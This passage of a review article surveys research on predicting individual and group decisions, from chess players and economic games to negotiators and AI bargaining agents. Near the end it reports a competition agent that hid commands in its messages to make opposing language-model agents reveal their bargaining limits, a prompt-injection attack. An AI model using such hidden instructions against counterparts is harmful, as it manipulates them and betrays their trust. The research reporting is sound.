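McIlroy-Young and colleagues, by contrast, had found an advantage throughout the game. The two results may be compatible, because McIlroy-Young's team studied much weaker players and retrained a whole network on each player's games, while Carlson fitted only 32 numbers per player. When Carlson did this for club players, knowing the player helped about five times as much at ratings of 1000 to 1250 as at 2250 to 2500. Weaker players choose from a wider range of plausible moves, which leaves more room for personal habits. In a separate test on new players, the 32 numbers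 made predictions worse when the system had seen only 10 of a player's moves, and began to help after about 60 moves, or roughly two games.

Neither Carlson nor Tang and colleagues retrained Maia-3 itself on thousands of games from each player, so it is unclear how much of the original 4 to 5 points would remain with a stronger general model.

### Recognising a player and predicting a move

The same models can also identify players from their games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 personal models on 100 games by an unnamed player and picked the model that matched the most moves. It belonged to the right player 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing. When they used only the player's blunders, accuracy was 99%. When they ignored the first 15 moves by each side, accuracy was only 55%.

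Other methods work with far more candidates. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022), by largely the same team, describes a program that identified the right player among 2,844 candidates 86% of the time, using 100 games without their opening moves. Omi and colleagues identified players among 47,864 candidates with 94.4% accuracy. Given about 20 games, the network that Maia4All uses to find similar prototypes could also identify the prototypes themselves, picking the right one 89% of the time from 1,100 candidates.

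These systems can identify a player reliably and still often fail to predict the player's next move, because identification combines weak clues from thousands of moves. Suppose the right model matches 55% of a player's moves and every other model matches 50%, which is close to what McIlroy-Young and colleagues found. Over 100 games, or about 4,000 moves, the right model should match around 2,200 moves and each wrong model around 2,000. Chance typically changes each total by only about 30, so the right model will almost always have the highest total, even though it gets 45% of individual moves wrong.

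The program that identified players among 2,844 candidates turns a set of games into a description of the player's style. Omi and colleagues note that it cannot produce moves, so it can identify a player but not predict the player's next move.

Sogliuzzo and colleagues found that a model can score better on a measure of playing style while getting worse at predicting moves. They compared the overall distribution of a player's moves with that of the model's, on a scale where 0 means identical. On this measure, two sets of games by the same player were always closer than sets by different players. When they let their adapted models search a few moves ahead, the average distance from the real player fell from 0.141 to 0.101, but move-matching accuracy also fell, from 45.5% to 26.3%. They caution that the search may have lowered the distance by smoothing out the distribution, without making the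 style more faithful.

The contrast is sharpest in *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026), a study of eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Hanna personalised a general model to each player in two ways and tested each version on held-out games. With both methods, each player's own version fitted that player's moves better than the other seven versions did. But the first method raised the predicted probability of the move actually played by only about 0.7% relative to the general model, for example from 50% to 50.3%.

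Hanna mainly asked whether models of two people can predict what happens when those people meet. He trained each player's model only on games against outsiders, had the models play each other, and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight players. With general models, about 55% of the simulated games would have needed a different opening to match the real mix of openings. The second method reduced this to 44% but did not improve the predicted shares of wins, draws and losses. The first method slightly improved those predicted shares but barely improved the match in openings. Each pair had played only 25 to 131 real games, so even a perfect model would have shown a sizeable mismatch.

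### Why most decisions are harder to predict

Few people leave a record of any other kind of decision that compares with a chess player's past games. A regular player faces dozens of choices per game under the same rules, and many early positions recur. By contrast, someone may negotiate a salary only a few times in her life, each time with a different employer and in a different job market.

The record of a chess game also includes almost everything relevant that an observer could see, because it contains the position on the board and the clock. Carlson still had to check who was making the moves, and he removed the accounts of chess programs and suspected cheats, which had supplied at least three-quarters of the moves in his data from players rated above 3000. By contrast, the available record of a negotiator's decisions may consist of a few final offers, without the advice she received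 or the alternatives she rejected.

A chess player usually has only a few dozen legal moves. For players rated above 2500, the move played was among Maia-3's 16 most likely more than 99% of the time. A negotiator is less constrained and can propose terms that nobody has considered, bring in a third party or stop replying.

A chess player nearly always wants to win, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues chose players whose strength had stayed steady. Their models were slightly more accurate on games played after the training period than on other test games, so these players' habits evidently did not change much. But a buyer who cared mainly about price last month may now care more about closing the deal quickly, and a model fitted to her earlier offers would still reflect her old priorities.

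## Predicting choices in economic games and strategic dilemmas

Researchers who study decisions about money lack long records like those of chess players, so they usually pay volunteers to make a few choices under unfamiliar rules. Some tasks are gambles, in which chance decides the outcome, and others are games, in which the payoff also depends on another person's choice. Because each volunteer makes so few choices, most of this research predicts how a group's choices will be distributed rather than what one member will do.

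### Groups of strangers in new games

*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) starts from a game in which two players each request an amount between 11 and 20, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other receives a bonus. Someone who ignores the other player will ask for 20. Someone who expects a request of 20 will ask for 19, someone who expects 19 will ask for 18, and so on. Economists call the number of these steps a player's level of reasoning.

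Language models don't reproduce human play in this game by default. Discover Magazine's *How AI Systems Fail the Human Test* reports that Yuan Gao and colleagues at Boston University had models from the ChatGPT, Claude and Llama families play it a thousand times each, and none produced results similar to people's. Manning and Horton therefore gave GPT-4o instructions describing different levels of reasoning, then mixed the simulated players in the proportions that best matched fewer than 200 real players. They also tried simulated players based on historical figures and on Myers-Briggs personality types. These sometimes matched people's choices in one version of the game but failed in others.

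The main test used games that nobody had played before. Manning and Horton defined 883,320 of them by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it, among other things. They drew 1,500 at random and recruited about three people to play each game once. After exclusions, the data covered 4,249 people and 1,490 games.

They then compared how much probability different predictors assigned to the choices people made. The alternatives included the equilibrium strategy and the cognitive hierarchy model, a standard theory in which some players choose at random and the others each respond to a mixture of players who reason less deeply than they do.

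| Rival predictor | Probability the simulated players gave to people's actual choices, relative to the rival |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special instructions | 1.54 times as much |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 times as much |
| Equilibrium | 1.38 times as much |
| Equal probability for every option | 1.22 times as much |

The simulated players beat every rival, but the rivals were weak. A predictor that gave every option the same probability (last row) came closer to the simulated players' performance than either theory or plain GPT-4o did. The cognitive hierarchy model might have done better with a different setting for how deeply people reason, since Manning and Horton had to take theirs from earlier studies. They added that comparison after registering their plans. Both have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software ran the simulations.

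About 24% of people chose the option that the simulation predicted was most likely, and 53% chose one of its top three. The games had between 5 and 20 options, so a random guess would have been right about 9% of the time. This is a good result for games with no previous data, and it would help someone designing an auction or a bonus scheme for thousands of strangers. But the simulation made the same prediction for everyone who played a given game, so this is still a result about populations.

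Centaur, which Binz and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in 2025, covers a much wider range of behaviour. They further trained one of Meta's Llama models on more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur takes an experiment's instructions and a participant's choices so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. In almost all of these experiments, it predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models did.

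Those new participants had taken part in the same experiments as the people in the training data. Manning and Horton argue that splitting one dataset in two to test a model cannot show whether it has learned what drives people's choices or only the pattern in that dataset. Binz and colleagues partly address this by also testing Centaur on altered experiments and on some from new domains. People also often repeat their choices within an experiment, so a model given someone's last ten choices can predict the eleventh quite well without much use of the task description. Such a model would be of little help in predicting a person's first decision in a new situation.

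### Seventy-four traits per person

The boldest claim about predicting individuals comes from a company, OMGene AI Lab. *Decoding the Human Factor* (Yellin, Ezra and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Large Behavioral Model, which it built by further training a small Llama model. Volunteers completed a long series of psychological questionnaires, and the team condensed their answers into 74 traits such as impulsivity, optimism and tolerance of uncertainty. The volunteers also answered questions, most with five possible answers, about some of 55 scenarios involving trust, conflict or risk. Some scenarios were hypothetical, while others were events in the volunteers' own lives, such as a time when a manager pressed them to break a rule.

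The team trained the model on three-quarters of the scenarios and tested it on the rest. They repeated the test with different numbers of traits and also ran it on models that received the traits only in their instructions.

| Traits given | Large Behavioral Model | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Grok 4 | Llama without further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.480 | 0.464 | 0.370 | 0.427 |
| 10 | 0.564 | 0.468 | 0.384 | 0.424 |
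| 20 | 0.622 | 0.460 | 0.384 | 0.427 |
| 40 | 0.615 | 0.472 | 0.399 | 0.428 |
| 74 | 0.628 | 0.468 | 0.379 | 0.427 |

The trained model was about as accurate as Claude when given five traits and 16 points more accurate when given 20. Further traits made little difference. Longer profiles barely improved the other models' accuracy. This resembles the result for digital twins, where the language models made poor use of long personal records.

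Yellin and colleagues don't report how often the most common answer to each question would have been right. They give 0.20 as the level of chance, which is correct for a random guess among five options but too low as a baseline for individual prediction, because a model can beat it by giving everyone the most common answer. With the five standard personality traits, the untrained Llama model had an accuracy of about 0.43 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.24. Balanced accuracy averages the success rate over the different answers, so a model that always gives the same one of five answers scores 0.20. Llama's score was close to that, so it was evidently giving much the same answer to nearly everyone.

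Always guessing the most common answer would therefore probably score at least 0.43, and possibly much more. In Park and colleagues' survey of Americans, that guess was right 59% of the time. The Large Behavioral Model's 0.48 with five traits may well fall short of such a baseline. Its 0.62 with 20 traits is more likely to beat it, but we can't tell by how much without the baseline's actual score.

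The rise from 0.48 to 0.62 is stronger evidence of individual prediction than either number alone, because a guess based only on the question does not improve when the profile gets longer. But the traits may not explain the whole rise. The team split the data by scenario, not by person, so the same volunteers could appear in both training and test data. The model could then use a detailed profile partly to identify a volunteer and draw on that person's answers in other scenarios. That would still be individual prediction, but it would not carry over to a stranger who has only filled in the questionnaires.

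The model also received part of the volunteer's account of the event. In one published example, it had to predict whether a young man disclosed a mistake at work, and its input included his reply to a question about what information he chose to conceal and from whom. The input in another example included how much the decision later harmed the volunteer's relationship with his manager. Someone predicting these decisions in advance would not have this information.

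Another reason for caution is that the volunteers signed up through the company's app or through people they knew, and they reported what they had done or would do, so the team never observed a decision. The paper also gives two accuracies for Grok 4 with five traits, 0.454 and 0.370, without explaining the difference. An independent test on new people, with the most common answer as a baseline, would be much more informative than another version of the model with more traits.

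### The same person against a different opponent

People in a game respond to the other player as well as to the rules, so a method that predicts their choices against one opponent may fail when they face another. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues collected a dataset to study this problem in *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (2025). A program plays a travel agent who wants to sell a hotel stay. It sees seven scored reviews of the hotel and sends one of them, without the score, to a human player. The player then decides whether to go, and earns a point for accepting a good hotel or declining a bad one. A hotel counts as good if its average score is at least 8.

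The 12 travel agents followed different strategies. A greedy agent always sent the best review. An honest one sent the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. Another sent the best review if the player had accepted the previous offer, and an average one if she had not. Each of the 245 players faced six of these agents for ten rounds at a time, and had to reach a target score before moving on to the next. The players made 87,000 decisions, about 355 each.

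The researchers trained their predictor on people who had faced one set of six agents and tested it on different people who faced the other six. To prepare it for unfamiliar agents, they also trained it on simulated players who followed simple rules of thumb and made better decisions over time, whichever agent they faced. This improved accuracy by 7.1% in the hardest 15% of cases.

An AI system that uses a prediction to choose its strategy has the same problem. If its data on a customer come only from her dealings with honest sellers, it has little basis for predicting how she will react once it starts to exaggerate. More data from the same kind of seller would not help much.

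People may also act differently because they know they are facing an AI. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment with £3 prizes, in which people had to guess a fraction of the group's average guess. They chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, which makes sense if they expected the models to reason further ahead. But in a tournament of Colonel Blotto reported in *Not Yet* (2026), where players secretly divided their forces between several battlefields, people beat the language models' strategies and hardly changed their own when the mix of human and AI opponents changed.

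### Predicting people as too rational

Gambles and simple games are well suited to studying prediction errors because researchers can calculate what a perfectly rational player would do and then check whether the predictions err in a consistent direction.

The usual measure of a gamble's worth is its expected value, the average payoff over many repetitions. A 50% chance of $100 has an expected value of $50. Someone who cares only about expected value would choose the gamble over a certain $40, but many people would take the $40.

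In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five language models from 2024 to predict what a participant would choose in 9,831 problems. Each problem was a choice between two gambles that at least 15 people had answered. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before it answered, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The published errors imply that GPT-4o predicted the higher-value option in about 97% of the problems, while most participants chose it in about 74%.

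GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of only 0.61 with people's choices, and the best model, GPT-4-Turbo, reached 0.64. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions were less rational (0.28) but also less accurate (0.48), so simply stopping a model from reasoning is not a remedy.

Reasoning raised the correlation between Llama-3-70B's predictions and people's choices from 0.53 to 0.62, but it also raised the typical error in the predicted share of people choosing an option from about 34 to 40 percentage points. One likely reason for the larger error is that the models that reasoned gave the same answer every time, as if all participants would agree, when people were often divided. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys, GPT-4o made predictions that were less rational and closer to what the human participants had done.

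The digital twins in Twin-2K-500 erred in the same direction when they accepted a risky vaccine that many people refused. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data may be part of the cause, because editing removes people's mistakes from books and articles.

People make a similar error about each other, which makes the models' error hard to notice. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues showed the models 47 choices between bundles of sweets and asked which choices revealed the strongest liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, and both were close to the ranking expected if the chooser is rational. Earlier research also found that people expect others to be more risk-neutral than they are. A manager who reviews an AI system's predictions may therefore find the wrong ones convincing, because the manager also assumes that people are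 more rational than they are.

In games, a player can also lose by assuming that others reason too well. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a number-guessing game called the beauty contest. In their version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to half the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best choice about 25. If everyone worked that out, the best choice would be about 12.5, and repeating this reasoning forever leads to the equilibrium of 0. But real players usually stop after a step or two. If their average is 30, the target is 15, and a player who picks 0 will lose to one who picks 12.

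According to ARY News' *AI models think humans are smarter than they actually are, study finds*, the researchers described the opponents as anything from first-year undergraduates to experienced game theorists. The models adjusted their numbers to the description. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports that five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still treated people as far more sophisticated than people are. HSE University, where most of the researchers work, adds that the models often lose because they play too cleverly.

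The adjustment suggests that the models captured some differences between groups but overestimated everyone's reasoning. Manning and Horton's results support this. GPT-4o predicted human play much better, without retraining, once they told it to simulate players with limited reasoning. An error with a consistent direction is easier to correct than a random one, at least for a group. But the same correction does not show which of two undergraduates will stop after one step of reasoning and which will go on to a third.

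### Newer models

Most of the evidence on models from late 2025 and 2026 concerns what they choose for themselves, not what they predict people will choose. In 2024, the two were similar. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the choices itself, its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value, almost as high as the correlation for its predictions of people.

Indirect evidence suggests that the problem remains. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 99% of trials where the gamble had a higher expected value than the safe option, and in 3% where it had a lower one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed expected value less strictly, at 84% and 11%. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a four-parameter formula to choices between gambles. Its predictions correlated with the actual choices at 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason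 before answering, and at 0.79 for people.

The trend depends on the task, though. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on classic experiments from economics and psychology. More advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as how likely an event is.

A model can make human-like choices on a different basis from people. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT-5.4, choose between standard and premium products. Like people, the models picked the premium product more often when the purchase was described as a treat. In people, such a description is supposed to work by making quality matter more and price matter less. The researchers could measure this in ten of the models, and found both shifts in only 26% of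 the combinations of model and description. A model that matches human choices in familiar cases on a different basis may fail to match them when the prices or products change.

A model could also choose by expected value and still correctly predict that people will not, so direct tests of prediction are more useful. *Large Language Models Can Predict Human Strategic Decisions*, by Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann, reports such a test of GPT-5. The model read the messages that players had exchanged before three laboratory games and predicted what each player would do. Human forecasters read the same messages and were paid for accuracy. GPT-5 did consistently better than the forecasters and well above chance, especially when the players' interests were aligned and both could send messages.

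This is closer to individual prediction than most of the work on games, because the forecast is based on what the particular players have just written. But almost all of GPT-5's advantage came from recognising players who would cooperate. Both GPT-5 and the human forecasters were poor at anticipating who would defect. In games where defecting earns a player more, a model that expected everyone to maximise their own payoff would predict too many defections, so this error is the opposite of the one with gambles. A system designer therefore can't correct for excessive rationality everywhere, and would need to check the direction of the error in the situations where the system will be used.

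## Predicting and bargaining with negotiators

Unlike someone choosing between gambles, a negotiator makes offers partly to influence the other side, so her offers are imperfect evidence of what she wants. A system that bargains with her may try to estimate her priorities (which terms matter most to her) and her reservation value (the worst deal she would accept), or to predict her next offer or whether she will accept the system's next one. Her response will soon show whether a prediction about an offer or acceptance was correct, but outside an experiment, the estimates of her priorities and reservation value may never be checked.

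In most of the recent experiments, AI agents bargain with each other, so the results apply to people only if people bargain in the same way.

### What ten offers reveal

Programs bargained with people long before modern language models. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) cites 2010 work by Lin and Sarit Kraus on automated agents that exchanged offers with human participants. Most research of this kind involved negotiating several terms at once or negotiating by chat, so a good program needed some idea of what the person cared about.

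The usual way to represent this is a formula, which Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, also use. Each term of the deal has a weight, and each option for that term has a score between 0 and 1. The value of an offer *o* is

U(o) = Σ Wᵢ × Vᵢ(o)

where Wᵢ is the weight of term *i* and Vᵢ(o) is the score of the option that the offer contains. Suppose someone planning a shared holiday gives the destination a weight of 0.7 and the accommodation 0.3. She scores Paris at 1, Berlin at 0.4, a hotel at 1 and a hostel at 0.5. Paris with a hostel is then worth 0.85 to her and Berlin with a hotel only 0.58, so she would give up the hotel to keep Paris.

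A negotiator's opponent sees only her offers. The classic method for inferring her preferences from them assumes that people start with what they like best and concede first on what matters least. Whenever a term stays the same from one offer to the next, the method raises that term's score by 1 − t, where t is the share of the available time that has passed. It then divides each score by the total to estimate how much weight she gives each term. It also counts how often each option appears in her offers and treats frequent options as preferred.

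Suppose her first offer is Paris with a hotel. A fifth of the way through she proposes Paris with a hostel, and at three-tenths she repeats that offer. The destination has scored 0.8 + 0.7 and the accommodation 0.7, so the method estimates the weights at 0.68 and 0.32, very close to the truth. With only three offers, though, a single one can change the estimate considerably. If her third offer had been London with a hostel, the method would have estimated 0.53 and 0.47.

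According to Kuru and colleagues, human negotiators exchange no more than about ten offers on average. One of their test cases has four terms with five options each, so an opponent model has to estimate 4 weights, one per term, and 20 scores, one per option. Ten offers cover at most 10 of the 625 possible deals. The offers are also ambiguous, because someone who insists on an option, such as Paris, may really want it or may plan to trade it for something else.

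Offers reveal even less about a reservation value. If Tom offers €240 for Maria's bicycle, his limit is presumably at least €240. If he then refuses to pay €270, the price might be above his limit, or he might be waiting for a better one.

Kuru and colleagues describe several attempts to learn more about people's preferences from short negotiations. Keskin's team assumed that people concede in a regular pattern and looked for the order of preferences that best fitted it. This works less well when the person is inconsistent. Nazari's team also used what people said about their preferences. Doğru's team improved the estimates by sorting people's arguments into types, but the method needs a fixed list of argument types and training data for each new subject. A language model can read the arguments without a fixed list or new training data.

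### Recovering hidden priorities

Kuru and colleagues tested eight language models on 60 negotiations of up to 20 rounds, over subjects such as a car or a holiday. The negotiators were four programs designed to concede roughly as people do. Each language model estimated all of one side's weights and scores from that side's offers alone. The researchers compared the results with those of the classic counting method and of Scientist, a later version that compares groups of offers instead of single ones.

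The table shows the published results averaged over the five subjects. The rank correlation measures how well the estimated order of all possible deals matched the true order. The error is how far the estimated value of a deal typically was from its true value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Rank correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Classic counting method | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.21 |
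| Grok 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Scientist | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Kuru and colleagues conclude that the language models generally outperformed the older methods, but the averages support a weaker claim. The classic method ranked the deals slightly better than any language model, mainly because it did far better on Island, the subject where the two sides' interests conflicted most. On the other four subjects, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were slightly ahead of it. Several language models were clearly better at estimating how much a deal was worth, which matters to a negotiator deciding how much to ask for in return for a concession.

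A correlation of about 0.75 is impressive after so few offers, but the test favoured the language models. Their instructions said that early offers show true ideals and that frequent changes to a term mean it is less important. The programs that produced the offers mostly followed these rules, but a person who opens with a bluff would break the first. The study also has no equivalent of the item mean, such as an estimate based on what negotiators in that role typically want, so it is unclear how much the offers improved predictions beyond a sensible guess.

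### Knowing what the other side wants

Better inference would help a negotiator only if it could use what it inferred. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026) tested this by giving AI negotiators the information they would otherwise have to infer. Agents run by the same language model, Qwen3-235B, played the buyer and the seller of a car. They had to settle ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. The researchers drew the agents' preferences at random for each trial, within limits such as the buyer always wanting a lower price.

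The experiment had four conditions, with 100 trials in each. The conditions differed in who received a summary of what the other side wanted: neither side, only the buyer, only the seller, or both. The summary ranked items as critical, important or flexible, and came with advice to the agent never to give up an item that was critical to the other side without getting something in return.

The team later repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-R1. In the table, 0 is the value of walking away and 1 is a side's ideal deal.

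| Who had the summary | Qwen3 buyer | Qwen3 seller | No deal | DeepSeek buyer | DeepSeek seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.640 | 0.411 | 11% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.627 | 0.448 | 5% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.710 | 0.395 | 10% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.681 | 0.440 | 8% |

When only the seller knew the other side's preferences, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The buyer's gain was about 0.07 with both models and is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss is less certain. It was 0.044, about 1.7 times its standard error (a measure of how much a result tends to vary by chance), and researchers usually want at least 2. In the repeat, the loss was only 0.016. The safer conclusion is that knowing the buyer's preferences did not help the seller.

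The averages probably cover only completed deals, because their standard errors are too small for failed negotiations to have been counted as 0. If each failure counted as 0, the Qwen3 buyer would do no better when the seller was informed (0.56) than when neither side was (0.57), and the seller's loss would be larger. The DeepSeek buyer would still gain.

The informed agents did register the information. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract the agents' beliefs about the other side from their written reasoning. By the middle of a negotiation, roughly 70% of the informed agents' beliefs named one of the other side's five strongest preferences and got its direction right, although sellers were slower to mention them. One informed buyer wrote before its first offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual servicing, and cared little about the trade-in value.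 The informed agents' instructions listed these preferences, which made the task much easier than inferring them from offers. Uninformed agents also did better than chance.

The agents made mistakes when they turned these beliefs into offers. If the buyer badly wants a luxury interior and the seller slightly prefers to supply a standard one, a seller who knows this should agree to the luxury interior and ask for a higher price. The sellers in the experiment often agreed without asking for more money. When the two sides wanted different options for terms such as the model, interior or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior got about the same price as sellers who did not, within $1,000.

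With Qwen3, the side that had the summary got the least in return for its concessions. The agent seems to have used its knowledge of what the other side wanted to decide what to give away.

In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the first price that either side named strongly predicted the final price, while the importance of price to each side had little relation to it. Cosentino and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. They did not assign the opening prices at random, so the experiment cannot show how much a seller would gain by starting higher.

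The researchers tried to improve the agents' bargaining by having both agents fill in a template before each offer, naming something to concede, something to demand in return, and a package combining the two. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no closer to being efficient. (A deal is efficient if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off.) In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller responded by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the seller's reversed the increase in the allowance that the buyer had asked for in return for the down payment.

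The information made deals more efficient, so it helped the pair even though its holder failed to profit from it. The agents' general instructions may partly explain that failure. They stressed the importance of reaching agreement and said that any deal above the reservation value was better than none, and the researchers set that value at the worst deal the rules allowed. An agent following this advice has little reason to hold out for a better deal. But buyers had the same instructions as sellers and came out ahead, so the instructions cannot explain the whole pattern.

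A human seller with the same list might well have used it better, or might have been just as accommodating. The experiment had no human negotiators on either side.

### Predicting the next move of an unfamiliar agent

Knowing someone's priorities is not enough to predict what they will do next. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, tried to predict decisions directly from a few past games. The players were 91 AI agents that student teams had built for a competition in December 2025. (Shapira also led the study of simulated travel agents, but that study had human players.) All the agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or its smaller version, but they differed in their instructions and in the rules the students had programmed around the model.

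The agents played two games, both with written messages. In one, they took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that usually lost value with each round. In the other, they haggled over the price of a single item. The predictor had to predict whether an agent would accept an offer and what it would propose next. It saw up to 16 of that agent's earlier games and a sample of decisions by 13 other AI agents.

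In the most accurate method, a small language model processed the game so far. The researchers took the numbers inside the network that represent this input, rather than the model's answer, and combined them with the offers and other facts about the game. They then gave everything to a program designed to make predictions from tables of data.

The researchers scored predictions of acceptance by how often the predictor gave a higher probability to an offer the agent accepted than to one it rejected. Guessing would score 0.5. In the division game, the best version scored 0.67 without any of the agent's past games and 0.83 with 16 of them. In the price game, the version that was best with 16 games improved only from 0.81 to 0.85.

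The score without past games reflects only how AI agents in general respond, so the improvement from 0.67 to 0.83 is fairly good evidence that the predictor can predict particular agents. Some of the improvement may come from learning how the students' agents as a group differed from the 13 others. Giving the predictor 16 games played by a different student's agent would show how much.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to make the predictions from the same 16 games, scored about 6 points lower than the best method at predicting acceptance in the division game. Its predictions of the next offer in that game were worse than always predicting the average offer, the same weakness that digital twins showed with survey answers. On a division of $10,000, the table-based method typically missed the next offer by $473, or by $552 without the numbers from inside the small language model.

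These agents are probably easier to learn than people. Some follow fixed rules, and an agent's instructions stay the same from one game to the next.

### Simulating the opponent before each offer

An agent that can predict replies can try out an offer before making it. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a negotiator that does this when it meets the same opponent repeatedly. The method adapts fictitious play, an old idea from game theory. In fictitious play, a player counts how often the opponent has made each move, assumes those frequencies will continue, and chooses the best response to them, with a little randomness so that the opponent cannot exploit the pattern.

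Counting does not work for negotiation, because the same message rarely appears twice. So a language model reads the transcripts of earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent tends to bargain, and then plays the opponent's part. Before each real message, the negotiator generates five strategies and writes a message for each. It plays out the rest of the negotiation five times against the imitation, and sends the message that led to the highest payoff.

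The instructions also tell the imitation to lean towards outcomes that favour the negotiator whenever it is unsure what the opponent would do. This deliberate overconfidence in the opponent model encourages the negotiator to try ambitious offers and learn from the replies. That is reasonable over a long series of deals, but someone selling her only house may not want to risk the sale on an experiment.

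In the main test, a buyer with a budget of 63 and a seller with costs of 43 bargained over an item, so they had 20 to divide. The opponents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how much each of three methods added to an unaided negotiator's reward, on the paper's scale. In the first method, a language model scores candidate messages without simulating the opponent.

| Negotiator | Role | Scoring the messages | Simulation with independently drawn messages | Simulation with five strategies |
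|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Buyer | +0.7 | −1.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Seller | +2.1 | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3 | Buyer | +4.1 | +1.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3 | Seller | +18.1 | +11.6 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | Buyer | −1.8 | −1.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | Seller | +10.6 | −1.3 | +14.7 |

The full method gave the best result in every row, although its lead was sometimes far smaller than the margin of error. Without the varied strategies, simulating the opponent did worse than simple scoring in four of the six rows. A good opponent model helps little if the messages it compares are nearly the same.

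When the researchers asked the models to do the brainstorming and simulation within their own reasoning instead of in separate steps, all three models gained less in this game than with the full method. This may help explain the Salesforce result. Those agents had the relevant facts in their reasoning, but nothing made them work out how the other side would respond to each possible offer.

Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a bad opponent model can distort the simulation's payoff estimates. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the predicted probabilities of the opponent's replies at each turn are wrong by at most some amount. The estimated payoff of a strategy is then wrong by no more than the sum of those amounts over the opponent's remaining turns. If the opponent has five turns left and each prediction may be off by up to 0.1, the estimate may be off by up to 0.5, half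 the full range of payoffs.

The paper gives the same limit for the loss from choosing the strategy that looks best, but that loss can be twice the limit. For example, two final offers that pay the same might each have a predicted 50% chance of acceptance. If the true chances are 40% and 60%, each prediction is off by 10 points, but choosing the worse offer lowers the chance of a deal by 20 points.

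### Making an opponent reveal its limit

Some AI negotiators avoid having to predict their opponents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition organised by MIT researchers, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and played about 120,000 negotiations against each other. The agent that won the most value for itself hid commands in its messages that made opponents disclose their bargaining positions. It then questioned any offer worse than what they had disclosed.

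This trick, known as prompt injection, works only if the opponent is a language model that follows instructions in text it should only read. It also lowered the agent's overall ranking, because opponents rated the experience of dealing with the agent among the worst 4% in the competition.

The agent with the best combined results prepared more conventionally. Before negotiating, it had to analyse its own goals, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities. It also had safeguards against revealing its plans. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of agents. Because its instructions covered all of this, the result doesn't show how much its analysis of the other side contributed.

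In the competition, where AI agents negotiated with each other, agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but got less from each one, while more dominant agents got more. Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people play 1,550 negotiations against the agents, and were still collecting data when they wrote the paper. People's ratings of the agents correlated at 0.54 with ratings from other AI agents. That is some evidence that people like warm agents too, but it does not show that they would make the same concessions as AI agents.

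### People bargaining with AI

In March 2026, Fu and colleagues recruited 78 participants at the University of Osaka, mostly students, who each played ten rounds of a bargaining game for real money. One group played against other people, and the other two knowingly played against GPT-5.4.

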